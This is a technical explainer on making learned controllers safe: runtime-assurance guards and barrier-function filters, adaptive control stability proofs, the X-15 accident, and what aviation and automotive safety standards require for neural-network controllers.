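The monitor checks the margin every 0.1 s, so once it approves the learned controller, it can't intervene until the next check. In the worst case, the car accelerates at 2 m/s² for the whole step. It then travels 0.1v + 0.01 metres and gains 0.2 m/s, which adds (0.4v + 0.04)/6 metres to its stopping distance. Braking by the lead car takes nothing more from the margin, because every metre that car covers while braking fully also comes off its remaining stopping distance. The total loss is just under v/6 + 0.02 metres, which gives the rule:

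let the learned controller act if margin ≥ v/6 + 0.02; otherwise brake.

If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the guard intervenes when the gap falls below 5.02 m. If the lead car is instead travelling at 20 m/s, the guard intervenes below 88 m. A second step of delay would raise the 5.02 m threshold to about 10 m.

A 5 m gap at motorway speed is far below the 52 m the driving rule requires. This guard only prevents collisions, so the learned controller must keep a comfortable distance. A guard for the 52 m rule would need a different margin.

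### What has to be proved

The safety proof for this guard has four parts:

- The margin is not negative at the start.
- While the backup brakes, the margin never falls. The following car's stopping distance shrinks by every metre it travels, and the lead car's shrinks by no more than the distance that car travels.
- If the monitor approves the learned controller, the margin stays at zero or above until the next check, for every acceleration from −3 to 2 m/s².
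- A collision is impossible without a negative margin. At the moment of impact, the gap would be zero and the following car would be faster, so v²/6 would exceed w²/6.

Every control step therefore begins and ends with a margin of at least zero, and the proof covers unlimited time. The proof depends only on the range of accelerations the learned controller can request. The same proof holds for a PID controller, a network with a billion parameters or a random number generator, and engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

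They still have to show that the monitor, switch and backup software work correctly and on time, that the sensors are accurate enough, and that the brakes deliver 3 m/s². The proof also doesn't cover how well the car drives. A network that constantly triggers the backup would be safe but useless, so they also need to test the network's performance.

Researchers disagree about how much effort should go into verifying the backup. The survey *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that puts most of the verification effort into the backup, monitor and switching logic, and another that makes no assumptions about the backup's safety. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, take the second view and replace the advance proof of the backup with checks during operation. This allows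 the backup to be an MPC controller or a neural network. In one of their case studies, groups of simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoid colliding with each other, even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands. However, the checks use computing time while the system is running.

### Shields and barrier-function filters

A Simplex switch replaces the learned command entirely, which can be more than the situation requires. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) defines preemptive shielding as removing unsafe actions in advance and letting the learned controller choose from the rest. Looking only one step ahead isn't enough because the car may already be going too fast to stop, which is why Kresse and colleagues repaired earlier actions. The stopping margin avoids this problem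 because it accounts for the whole stop.

A safety filter instead looks for the smallest sufficient change to the learned command. If h is a barrier function, a is the acceleration and a_learned is the network's proposal, the filter solves

minimise (a − a_learned)²

subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) × h(current state) and −3 ≤ a ≤ 2.

The number κ, between 0 and 1, limits how much of the margin the system may use up in one step. When the network's proposal already meets the constraints, the filter does not change it.

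The stopping margin can serve as h. At 30 m/s, one step at acceleration a uses up to about 3 + a metres of it. Suppose that only 2.5 m remains and the network requests 1 m/s², which could use 4 m. The guards would respond as follows:

| Guard | Acceleration in m/s² |
|---|---|
| Simplex switch | −3 |
| Shield offering whole numbers | −1, −2 or −3, as the network prefers |
| Filter with κ = 1 | −0.5 |
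| Filter with κ = 0.2 | −2.5 |

With κ = 1, the filter makes the smallest change but may use up the whole margin, so it might have to brake fully at the next step. With κ = 0.2, it intervenes earlier. At a margin of 25 m, it would already limit a request for 2 m/s², while the Simplex switch wouldn't intervene at all. The filter always has a solution in this example because full braking always meets the constraint, but with other barrier functions it may have none.

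Some filters avoid the optimisation by mixing commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use

command = (1 − λ) × requested command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h)).

If β is 1, the backup's share is 5% when h is 3, 37% when h is 1 and 100% when h is 0. To find h, the guard simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and takes the smallest margin along the predicted path. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) starts from a simpler guard for driving, which monitors how much room would be left if the car began braking now. When that room falls below a threshold, the guard mixes the policy's command with braking in a fixed ratio.

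### Tests on cars, aircraft and robots

*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a large simulated test of filters for cruise control. The test covered 11 frozen learned policies and one traditional driving rule in 2,400 episodes of up to 50 s each. In some episodes the car was heavier than usual, climbed a 3° slope or responded more weakly to commands. An episode counted as safe if the gap never fell below 3 + 1.5 × speed and the cars did not collide.

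A barrier-function filter with a single model of the car kept 74.4% of episodes safe and changed about 8% of the actions. A filter that required every action to be safe under eight different models kept 99.0% of episodes safe. No filter allowed a collision, and the filters differed mainly in how well they kept the required distance. Every run in this comparison used a filter, so the results don't show how often the policies would have failed without one. The eight models included all four combinations of weight, slope and response in the test, so the 99.0% result is little evidence of how the filter would perform in conditions that the designers had not listed.

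Early intervention seems to have helped. In a related set of runs, Zhou and colleagues used the same eight models but required only that the margin stay above zero at the next step, as with κ = 1. That filter kept 83.0% of episodes safe, compared with 99.0% for the filter that used κ = 0.2. The margin reflects the distance rule rather than a full stop, so a car can meet the rule in one step and have no action that meets it in the next. When the filter found no acceptable action, it braked as hard as it could, without a guarantee.

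Singletary and colleagues tested their guard on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 ft in the altitude test, and the pilot kept partial control throughout. The measured g-force exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the guard limited only the command and its model simplified the actuators. The guard also intervened fairly far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft oscillated gently when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. Singletary and colleagues report success on every test point, so their definition of success allows small violations.

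The untrusted controller in these flights was a person, so they tested the guard but not a neural network. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used neural network controllers on drones standing in for spacecraft, with a guard that enforced limits on position and speed.

Guards can have very little effect on performance when the learned controller rarely needs them. In *LabGuard* (2026), a guard for simulated laboratory robots intervened in at most 0.5% of cases on each task, without reducing task success. Performance can fall much more if the guard's corrections take a robot somewhere its policy has never been. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports that a barrier-function filter pushed real robot arms off their usual paths, and the policy often failed to recover. A filter that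 slowed the arms but kept them on their paths had a 37% higher success rate, so making the smallest change to a single command does not always disrupt the task least.

### Dependence on the guard

If the guard is active during training, the policy may learn to rely on it. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to study this and other effects, then tested them with the guard on and off. The table shows how often agents trained with PPO and a Simplex guard docked a spacecraft successfully.

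| Task and training | Guard on | Guard off |
|---|---|---|
| Docking in 2D, no penalty for interventions | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D, penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D, penalty | 89% | 92% |

The first group depended heavily on the guard. A small penalty for each intervention reduced this dependence in 2D, and in 3D the penalised agents did equally well with or without the guard. On a simpler pendulum task, agents showed no dependence on the guard, whether or not they were penalised. Agents with identical training settings but different random seeds also differed in how much they relied on the guard. Across all the experiments, agents that had trained without a guard and been penalised for breaking the safety rules performed most consistently when run without one.

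Whether a learned policy's dependence on its guard matters is partly a design choice. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and in operation so that the policy learns to avoid needless overrides. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), policies trained without a guard needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps as those trained with one, because the guard made it safe to wait longer between commands. But a policy that fails without its guard adds no protection if the guard breaks down. Testing the policy with the guard off is an easy way to check for this.

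### The ASTM standard

Aviation has a written standard for this kind of design. ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes runtime assurance as an alternative to the usual approach, in which every component has to meet strict development rules before the aircraft flies. It covers unmanned aircraft in particular. It replaced a 2017 edition, and ASTM lists it as active.

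The standard calls the untrusted part the complex function, which can be a neural network or a human pilot. It surrounds this function with an input manager that checks sensor data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Developers must build these four parts as rigorously as a safety assessment requires. That requirement does not apply to the complex function, so ASTM expects companies to be able to update it after certification with fewer changes to the approval. The standard does not grant approval, and users must determine which regulations apply.

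A guard's coverage is the set of conditions in which its monitor can detect a problem and some recovery function can deal with it. If the monitor works at altitudes up to 5,000 ft and the only recovery manoeuvre is safe above 500 ft, the coverage runs from 500 to 5,000 ft. The designer has to ensure that the guard operates only within its coverage.

The designer also has to quantify every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The standard recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate and preventing frequent switching, and advises against using a guard to make up for a badly designed complex function. Its first worked example is the automatic system that pulls up an F-16 about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force already uses such a system, so the principle is well established in aviation, although this guard overrides a human pilot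 rather than a learned controller.

### Mixing controllers without a verified backup

Song and colleagues also combined traditional and learned controllers in four systems from their benchmark. One version averaged the two commands. Another chose a controller at random every 0.1 s or every 1 s. The scenario-based version used a rule written for each system, such as giving control to whichever controller recovers better when the error is large. The table shows how many of 120 falsification searches found a violation for these combinations and for each controller alone.

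| System | Traditional | DDPG | Scenario-based | Average | Random, 0.1 s | Random, 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 21 | 2 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Fuel control | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 59 |
| Water tank | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemical reactor | 118 | 0 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 90 |

Random switching every second made the fuel and reactor systems easy to falsify. Song and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent control logic. The result resembles the earlier car-following example, in which alternating every second between two stable sets of gains made deviations grow. Switching every 0.1 s was much safer, probably because the plant barely moves between switches and so responds to something close to the average command.

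Song and colleagues conclude that scenario-based switching did best in most cases, judged on accuracy and stability as well as falsification. On falsification alone, averaging did as well as switching or better in all four systems. None of the mixtures had fewer violations than the DDPG controller on its own, so part of their advantage over the traditional controllers may come from including a good learned one.

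These mixtures had no verified backup and no proof that a switch would happen in time. The experiment therefore tests whether combining controllers improves their behaviour, but gives no evidence about a Simplex design's guarantees.

### When a guard fails or costs too much

A guard needs a safe manoeuvre from every state it allows. A car can usually stop, although braking hard on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision, a risk the stopping-distance rule doesn't cover. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the backup on the F-16 was a level 180° turn, whose radius is speed²/(g × tan of the bank angle). At 200 m/s and a 60° bank, the radius is about 2.4 km, so an aircraft flying straight at a boundary has to start turning at least that far away. For some plants, finding a backup that always works may be harder than training the network.

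The monitor also depends on accurate measurements. If the radar overestimates the lead car's speed by 1 m/s at 30 m/s, the monitor overestimates the margin by about 10 m, twice the margin at which it should intervene. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter can fail along with the planner if both use the same corrupted camera data. A separate sensor reduces this risk but adds cost.

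An incorrect model of the plant has similar effects. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s behind a lead car at 20 m/s. If ice halves the braking of both cars, the gap needed to stop behind the lead car grows from 83 to 167 m, before any allowance for delay. A monitor that still uses the braking rate for dry tarmac would switch far too late.

Replacing the verified backup with a learned one brings back the original problem. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) tested learned guards in 50 trials each. The unguarded controller broke the safety rule in 46% of trials. One guard reduced this to 2%, but another reduced it only to 22%. The less effective guard was too cautious and handed control to its learned backup so often that the backup ended up in states outside its training.

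Even a correct guard can cancel the learned controller's advantage. *Learning When to Act* reports one pendulum setting in which the guard took over on 80.6% of steps and the system behaved much like its LQR controller. The cruise control guard would have the same problem if the lead car could brake at 6 m/s² and the backup only at 3. With both cars at 30 m/s, the guard would need a gap of 80 m, so it would brake whenever the learned controller tried to follow at the normal 52 m. If the backup could also brake at 6 m/s², a gap of about 4 m would be enough. A stronger backup can therefore give the learned controller more freedom than a better network would.

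## What changes when the controller keeps learning in operation?

A proof about a learned controller applies to one set of parameters, so it no longer covers the controller if learning changes them during operation. For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the controller u = −0.7x halves any deviation at every step. If learning lowers the gain from 0.7 to 0.1, the loop becomes x⁺ = 1.1x and deviations grow by 10% per step, even though the proof for 0.7 is still correct.

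Engineers can verify the controller again after each update, prove that the update rule keeps the loop stable, or work out a safe range of parameters in advance and keep every update inside it. A guard whose proof doesn't depend on the learned controller, like the stopping-distance rule, stays valid when the controller changes.

### Verifying again after each update

Whether repeating a proof is practical depends on how often the parameters change. CORA verified the easier of the two navigation networks in 2.3 s, which is fast enough for a controller that updates once a day but not for one that updates every 0.1 s. The controller also has to keep its old parameters until the new proof succeeds, which may be unsafe if the plant has changed. For example, a car with worn brakes needs a new controller because the old model of the car is wrong, and a proof based on that model is of little value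 for either controller.

Verification tools can save time by reusing earlier work. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a branch-and-bound method that splits a problem into cases, such as "neuron 13 active" and "neuron 13 inactive", and starts the next problem from the same cases. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that instead saves combinations of active and inactive neurons it has found to be impossible. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

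Both methods answer a series of questions about one fixed network, so the 1.9 figure does not measure the saving after an update. The saved cases should remain useful when the weights change, because every neuron is still either active or inactive, and the tool only has to recompute the bounds. It would also have to recheck combinations that used to be impossible, since they may now be possible. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) cites work that studies changed weights directly, on transferring proofs between approximate versions of a network and on verification under "weight shift". A control loop probably allows less reuse, since a small change in the first command alters every later reachable set.

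### A proof that covers the update rule

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering that designs self-adjusting controllers. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces it to the 1950s. An early method, the MIT rule of 1958, moved each parameter in the direction that reduced the current error. It could make the control loop unstable, especially when the parameters responded late to the error. Researchers then began to derive the update rule and its stability proof together, which led to model-reference adaptive control.

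Suppose a plant with one state variable follows

rate of change of x = a·x + u,

where a is constant but unknown. The engineer writes down a reference model that behaves as the plant should:

rate of change of x_m = −x_m + r,

where r is the command signal. The controller is u = −k·x + r. If k equalled a + 1, the plant would match the model exactly. The controller doesn't know a, so it starts from a guess and updates k continuously:

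rate of change of k = γ·e·x, with e = x − x_m.

Here γ sets the speed of learning. If x is 3, x_m is 2 and γ is 0.5, then k rises by 1.5 per second. This is the right direction because x is positive and too high, and a larger k pulls it down harder.

For the proof, let k* stand for the ideal gain a + 1, and take the function

V = e² + (k − k*)²/γ.

From the equations above, e changes at the rate −e − (k − k*)·x. The rate of change of V is therefore

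2e·(−e − (k − k*)·x) + 2(k − k*)·e·x = −2e².

The update rule has this form so that the terms with the unknown k* cancel. V can never rise, so the error and the gain stay within limits, and a short further argument shows that the error goes to zero. Suppose a = 1, so that the plant is unstable without control and k* = 2. If the controller starts with k = 0, e = 0 and γ = 1, then V starts at 4, the error can never exceed 2, and k stays between 0 and 4.

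This proof covers every starting state, unlimited time and all the updates the rule makes. It does not show that k reaches k*. If x and x_m both settle at zero, the update stops even if k has not reached k*. Annaswamy and Fradkov consider this an advantage, since the system is safe before it has finished learning. To learn the true parameters as well, the controller needs a command signal that varies enough, a condition called persistent excitation.

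The assumptions are strict. The plant must have the stated form, with a constant a and no outside disturbance. The sensor must measure x exactly, and the actuator must deliver u at once. In the more general version, the strength of the actuator's effect can also be unknown, but the engineer must know its sign, because with the wrong sign each update would make the error worse.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

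Suppose a steady disturbance, such as a constant wind, adds 1 to the rate of change of x. Let r and x_m be zero, and let a and γ be 1. Then e equals x, and the gain k changes at the rate x², so it never decreases. Because x settles near 1/(k − 1), which is never zero, k keeps rising.

Without actuator delay, the rising gain is harmless because it makes the deviation smaller. If the actuator responds 0.1 s late, the loop is stable only while k is between 1 and about 15. Starting from 2, k reaches the upper limit after about 15 minutes, so a ten-minute test would miss the problem. Over those 15 minutes the deviation falls from 1 to 0.07, so the controller seems to improve steadily until it begins to oscillate. The oscillation increases x², which raises the gain even faster.

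Annaswamy and Fradkov compare this drift to windup in a PID controller. One remedy is a leak that constantly pulls the gain back towards zero. In the example, subtracting 0.01·k from the update rate makes the gain settle at about 5.3. But if the disturbance stops, the deviation settles near 0.1 instead of zero. Another remedy is to keep the gain within fixed limits. With either change, the proof usually shows that the error stays bounded, not that it disappears. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) adds that unmodelled dynamics and limits on the state or command make the guarantees non-global, so they may not hold from every starting state.

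Actuator limits cause a different failure. If u can only be between −1 and 1, then at x = 2 even the strongest command leaves x growing by 1 per second. The update rule responds to the growing error by raising k, which has no effect because the actuator is already at its limit. The controller can avoid learning from such errors by estimating how much of the error came from the undelivered part of the command and excluding that amount from the update. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, this keeps the state bounded from any starting point if the plant is stable without control, but only within a limited region if the plant is unstable.

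A command that never changes can also be a problem. Suppose the plant is x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the controller is u = −k₁x + k₂, and the target is x = 1. Both k₁ = 1.2, k₂ = 1 and k₁ = 2.3, k₂ = 2.1 hold x at exactly 1. A deviation disappears in one step with the first pair of gains, but changes sign and grows by 10% at every step with the second. As long as x stays at 1, the measurements are the same for both pairs, and small disturbances can move the gains from the safe pair towards the unsafe one. Then x starts to oscillate, which provides the information needed to correct the gains, and they recover until the next time. Engineers call this cycle bursting, and a search that simulates 50 s at a time could easily miss it.

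Annaswamy and Fradkov expect a neural network controller to be highly prone to bursting if the plant changes in a way the controller's training did not cover. They describe guarantees for that case as an open problem.

### The loss of an X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. One of them, the X-15-3, had an adaptive flight control system called the MH-96, which adjusted its own gains in flight. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) describes how the X-15-3 went out of control on 15 November 1967, at 230,000 ft and nearly five times the speed of sound. The accelerations incapacitated the pilot, Michael Adams, who died when the aircraft broke up or when it hit the ground.

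Barshi, Statler and Orr describe the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The aircraft spun, recovered into an inverted dive, and then went into a sustained oscillation in which its control surfaces moved at their maximum rate of 26° per second. A surface at its rate limit lags behind its commands, much like the late actuator in the example above.

Later analyses of the flight emphasize different causes. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the flight using a full model of the aircraft's motion and a detailed model of the MH-96, and proposed replacing the MH-96 with a "provably correct" adaptive controller. Orr and colleagues examined the whole aircraft and found that failures in electrical power, flight control and instruments combined with poor interface design to affect the pilot's decisions. These accounts are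 compatible, since a better update rule might have prevented the final oscillation but would not have fixed the electrical fault or the displays.

One accident is weak evidence about adaptive control in general. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the X-15 accident the only one in aerospace in which a vehicle with adaptive flight control lost its crew, but very few crewed vehicles have had such a system. The early designs were also immature; Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, note that those NASA tested in flight were all experiments or prototypes.

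Later work used theory that the designers of the MH-96 did not have. Annaswamy and Fradkov list the X-36 uncrewed research aircraft and the JDAM guided bomb among the later uses of adaptive control. In the 2000s, NASA also flew a modified F-15 with neural networks that adapted in flight. Adaptive control has still spread more slowly than MPC. Annaswamy and Fradkov suggest that few applications need real-time tuning and that it is complicated to implement.

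### Adapting only the last layer

The stability proof for model-reference control works because the unknown parameter multiplies a known signal. The weights in the hidden layers of a neural network don't have this simple role, so most adaptive designs with deep networks freeze the hidden layers and adjust only the last one. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, apply this idea to a drone. They estimate the force of the wind as

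force = φ(position, velocity) × a,

where φ is a frozen network and a is a short list of coefficients that the controller updates 50 times a second. The controller then cancels the estimated force.

The network φ trained on 12 minutes of flight data from six steady winds of up to 6.1 m/s. During training, a second network predicted the wind condition from the output of φ, and φ learned to make those predictions less accurate. As a result, φ captures effects common to all winds, and the coefficients capture those specific to the current wind. The update rule combines the error in the predicted force, the error in the drone's position and a leak term.

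O'Connell and colleagues prove that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

C₁·d + C₂·ε + C₃·(λ·|a| + rate of change of a).

Here d is the part of the force that no choice of coefficients could reproduce, ε is the measurement noise, λ is the strength of the leak, and the three values of C are constants. A poorly trained network increases d and therefore the error, but the proof still holds, and it doesn't require checking the network's activation patterns. The guarantee assumes that the drone can produce whatever force the controller commands, and O'Connell and colleagues leave actuator limits to future work.

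In the tests, the drone flew a figure-of-eight course in a wind tunnel. The table gives the average position error in centimetres. INDI and L1 are adaptive methods that estimate the unexplained force directly from recent measurements, without a neural network.

| Controller | No wind | Steady 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, with integral term | 10.8 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
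| L1 | 4.2 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly without its network | 5.0 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, network from another drone | 3.4 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every test, including those in winds twice as strong as any in its training data. But most of the improvement came from adaptation rather than from the neural network. In the varying wind, INDI alone achieved 84% of the reduction in error that Neural-Fly achieved over the traditional controller. The network matters most when the drone has only centimetres to spare, as in another test where it flew through gates with about 10 cm of clearance in a wind of 3.1 m/s. To prove that the drone will always clear such a gate, an engineer would need values for the constants and for the worst possible d, as well as proof that the motors stay within their limits.

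### Keeping updates within a verified range

For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, every gain from 0.3 to 2.1 shrinks a deviation by at least 10% per step. A learning algorithm can therefore change the gain at every step without destabilizing the loop, as long as the gain stays in that range. This works because x² is a Lyapunov function for all of these gains. With more state variables, checking each setting separately isn't enough, as the car-following example showed.

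Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, do something similar for a whole network. They start with a trained policy and a list of every state in which some action is unsafe. They compute a range for each parameter such that any network within these ranges chooses a safe action in all of those states. An ordinary learning algorithm can then update the network, but after each update the method moves any parameter outside its range back to the nearest edge. If a weight starts at 0.40 with a range of 0.37 to 0.43 and an update raises it to 0.45, the method sets it to 0.43.

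Suppose three of four actions are safe. If the network gives them a combined probability above 75%, at least one of them has more than 25% and the unsafe action has less, so the most probable action is safe. The method uses interval arithmetic to show that the combined probability stays above 75% across the whole range of parameters.

In one experiment, a policy learned to cross a small frozen lake with holes in the ice, then adapted to a second lake with holes in different places. The researchers repeated this ten times and tested the adapted policies on the first lake.

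| Method of adapting | Safe runs on the first lake | Reached the goal on the second |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing important parameters | 60% | 100% |
| Verified ranges | 100% | 100% |

Here the guarantee did not reduce performance, although it did so modestly on a larger lake. The task was fairly easy for all three methods because the network's inputs included a label for the current lake. In a second game, without that label, every run on the original task was safe even after unrestricted learning, but the controller would still have chosen unsafe actions in some states those runs didn't visit.

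The guarantee covers only the original task. If a policy adapts to a new lake, it isn't guaranteed to avoid the new holes. Likewise, a car that adapts to worn brakes wouldn't be guaranteed to brake safely with them. The method also needs a finite list of states, whereas a car's gap and speed vary continuously. The verified ranges may be too narrow to contain any policy that does the new task well.

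### Frozen controllers with a memory

A controller can also adapt without changing any parameters if it remembers recent observations. A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers m from each step to the next:

u = π(x, m) and m⁺ = g(x, m).

When a drone picks up a load, it responds more weakly to the same commands. These responses change m, and a well-trained network then commands more thrust. The functions π and g never change, so a proof stays valid throughout the flight.

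However, the proof has to cover the memory as well as the plant, because the same x can now lead to different commands. A plant with 4 state variables and a network with 64 memory values have 68 variables in total, and the number of boxes in branch-and-bound can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Even a controller that only stores its last ten readings of three quantities has 30 inputs. The memory usually starts at zero, which keeps the starting set small, but a proof over 5 s covers only the memory values that can arise in that time. A sensor fault could also leave the memory in a state that never occurred in training, and the controller might keep behaving badly after the sensor recovers.

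The difference between memory and learning is partly a matter of naming. In the model-reference controller, k could also be called memory, because the rule that updates it is fixed. The function V contains both e and k, so that proof already covers the controller's internal state. The proof is short because k is the only extra number and the engineer chose its update rule to suit the proof. Training a recurrent network only for reward does not produce such a function, so engineers would have to find one that works for all 68 variables.

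## What evidence do safety standards ask for, and can a learned controller supply it?

Before an aircraft or car goes on sale, its maker has to convince a regulator or safety assessor that the control software is safe. Test results and proofs are part of the evidence, but most safety standards concentrate on how engineers developed the software, because testing alone can't show that it meets the target failure rates. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate by testing would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

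### Evidence for conventional software

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, assigns each piece of software a level from A to E according to the harm its failure could cause. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, such as an airliner's flight controls, and has 71 objectives. Level D, where a failure would have minor effects, has 26.

The developer breaks high-level requirements into low-level requirements, writes code to meet those, and records which item each one comes from. In a cruise controller, for example, the requirement to restore the gap when it is too short leads to a low-level requirement to compare the gap with 10 + 1.4 × speed, and then to a line of code that makes the comparison. Being able to follow this chain in either direction is called traceability, and it helps reviewers find requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement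 calls for.

Engineers then write tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercise. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own. For the rule "brake if the gap is short and the car is moving", two tests can make the decision true and false, but MC/DC needs three: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false and one with only the second false. If the tests miss some code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

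ISO 26262 applies similar methods to faults in car electronics. Its levels, A to D, depend on how severe an injury could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation and how easily the driver could prevent harm. It also calls for failure analysis, in which engineers consider what would happen if a component gave a wrong, late or missing output, and work backwards from each hazard to the combinations of faults that could cause it. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, has four levels. At the third level, a continuously operating safety function should fail dangerously less than once in 10 million hours. For software, the standard recommends development and testing techniques for each level, rather than a direct demonstration of such a rate.

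ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because a function is inadequate for the situation, such as when a camera mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. Developers have to look for hazardous situations they had not anticipated and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Falsification suits this standard well because it searches for situations in which a controller violates its requirements. The cruise control violations described earlier belong in this category, since both the traditional and the learned controllers were working as built.

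### What changes with trained weights

The program that runs the competition's cruise control network is short. It multiplies and adds numbers, replaces negative results with zero and repeats this for each layer. Engineers can trace, review and test it like any other program. Its running time is also easier to bound than an MPC solver's, because the program performs the same operations at every step.

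However, structural coverage provides almost no evidence of how the network drives. A single test runs every statement in the program. Some neurons will normally be active during the test and others inactive, so the program's check for negative numbers comes out both true and false. Each decision in such a program has only one condition, so the test also achieves full MC/DC. Yet the network could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and the test has tried one per control step.

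The driving behaviour depends on the parameters, or weights. DO-178C's rules for such data include checking that the values are correct. An engineer can say what a speed limit or a PID gain should be, but a single weight in a network has no correct value on its own. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes learned functions as inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns that breaking requirements down into smaller ones may not fully describe what a learned system does.

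Engineers can still analyze failures at the network's inputs and outputs as they would for a PID controller, for example by asking what happens if the network outputs a full-acceleration command when the gap is short. But they can't extend this analysis to the network's internal parts, because no particular group of neurons necessarily calculates the safe distance.

Learned controllers also take more work to change. If the safe distance rises from 10 + 1.4 × speed to 10 + 1.6 × speed, an engineer can edit one line of a traditional controller and use traceability to decide which tests to repeat. Retraining a network may change every weight, so the engineer has to repeat all the tests of its behaviour. The small patches that ReachECO makes to cell-based controllers would reduce this work.

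Other controllers besides neural networks have this problem. One test may cover most of an MPC solver's code, even though the controller's behaviour depends on its model and cost function. Likewise, a large lookup table needs only a few lines of code. The main difference from neural networks is that a reviewer can check what an MPC constraint such as "brake at no more than 3 m/s²" means.

### Evidence from data and training

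SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aerospace standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), examines why developers can't rely on the existing standards for AI. According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the report concludes that these standards are inadequate and that the industry needs new ways to show compliance.

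Much of the European work builds on the W-shaped development process in EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021). Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and testing on the way up. The W adds a second V for learning. Developers set requirements for the learned component, prepare the data, train the model and verify the training. They then implement the model, verify it again in the form that will run on the aircraft, and check it against the original requirements. A separate step verifies the data and learning independently.

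EASA's guidance uses the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the component must work, as the standard for judging the data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) says the domain must also provide a framework for selecting, collecting and preparing the data. For cruise control, the domain might include speeds up to 40 m/s, slopes up to 6° and wet roads, but exclude ice. A reviewer could then check whether the data include hard braking on a wet slope.

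This is harder to apply to reinforcement learning (RL), because the training data come from a simulator and depend on what the policy does, so the evidence would have to cover the simulator too. The drone network that trained without motor delay would be a good test of such a review, because its training could have included millions of varied flights and still omitted the effect that made it fail.

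### Aviation guidance in 2026

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and leaves RL for a later edition. Most of the learned controllers in the earlier comparisons used RL, so this edition is of little help to their developers. EASA would initially accept supervised learning only in components below the two highest assurance levels, A and B, so even a network trained to imitate an autopilot would be excluded from a Level A function. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, EASA would accept only Level D.

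EASA says it has little experience with the guidance and that some methods for meeting the most demanding objectives don't exist yet. One difficulty is bounding how much worse a network might perform in operation than in its tests.

The guidance also prohibits lowering the assurance level of individual items inside the component that contains the network. That component includes the ordinary software that processes the network's outputs, so adding a limiter there would not let developers build the network to a lower level. A guard in a separate part of the system may be treated differently, and ASTM F3269 is designed for that arrangement.

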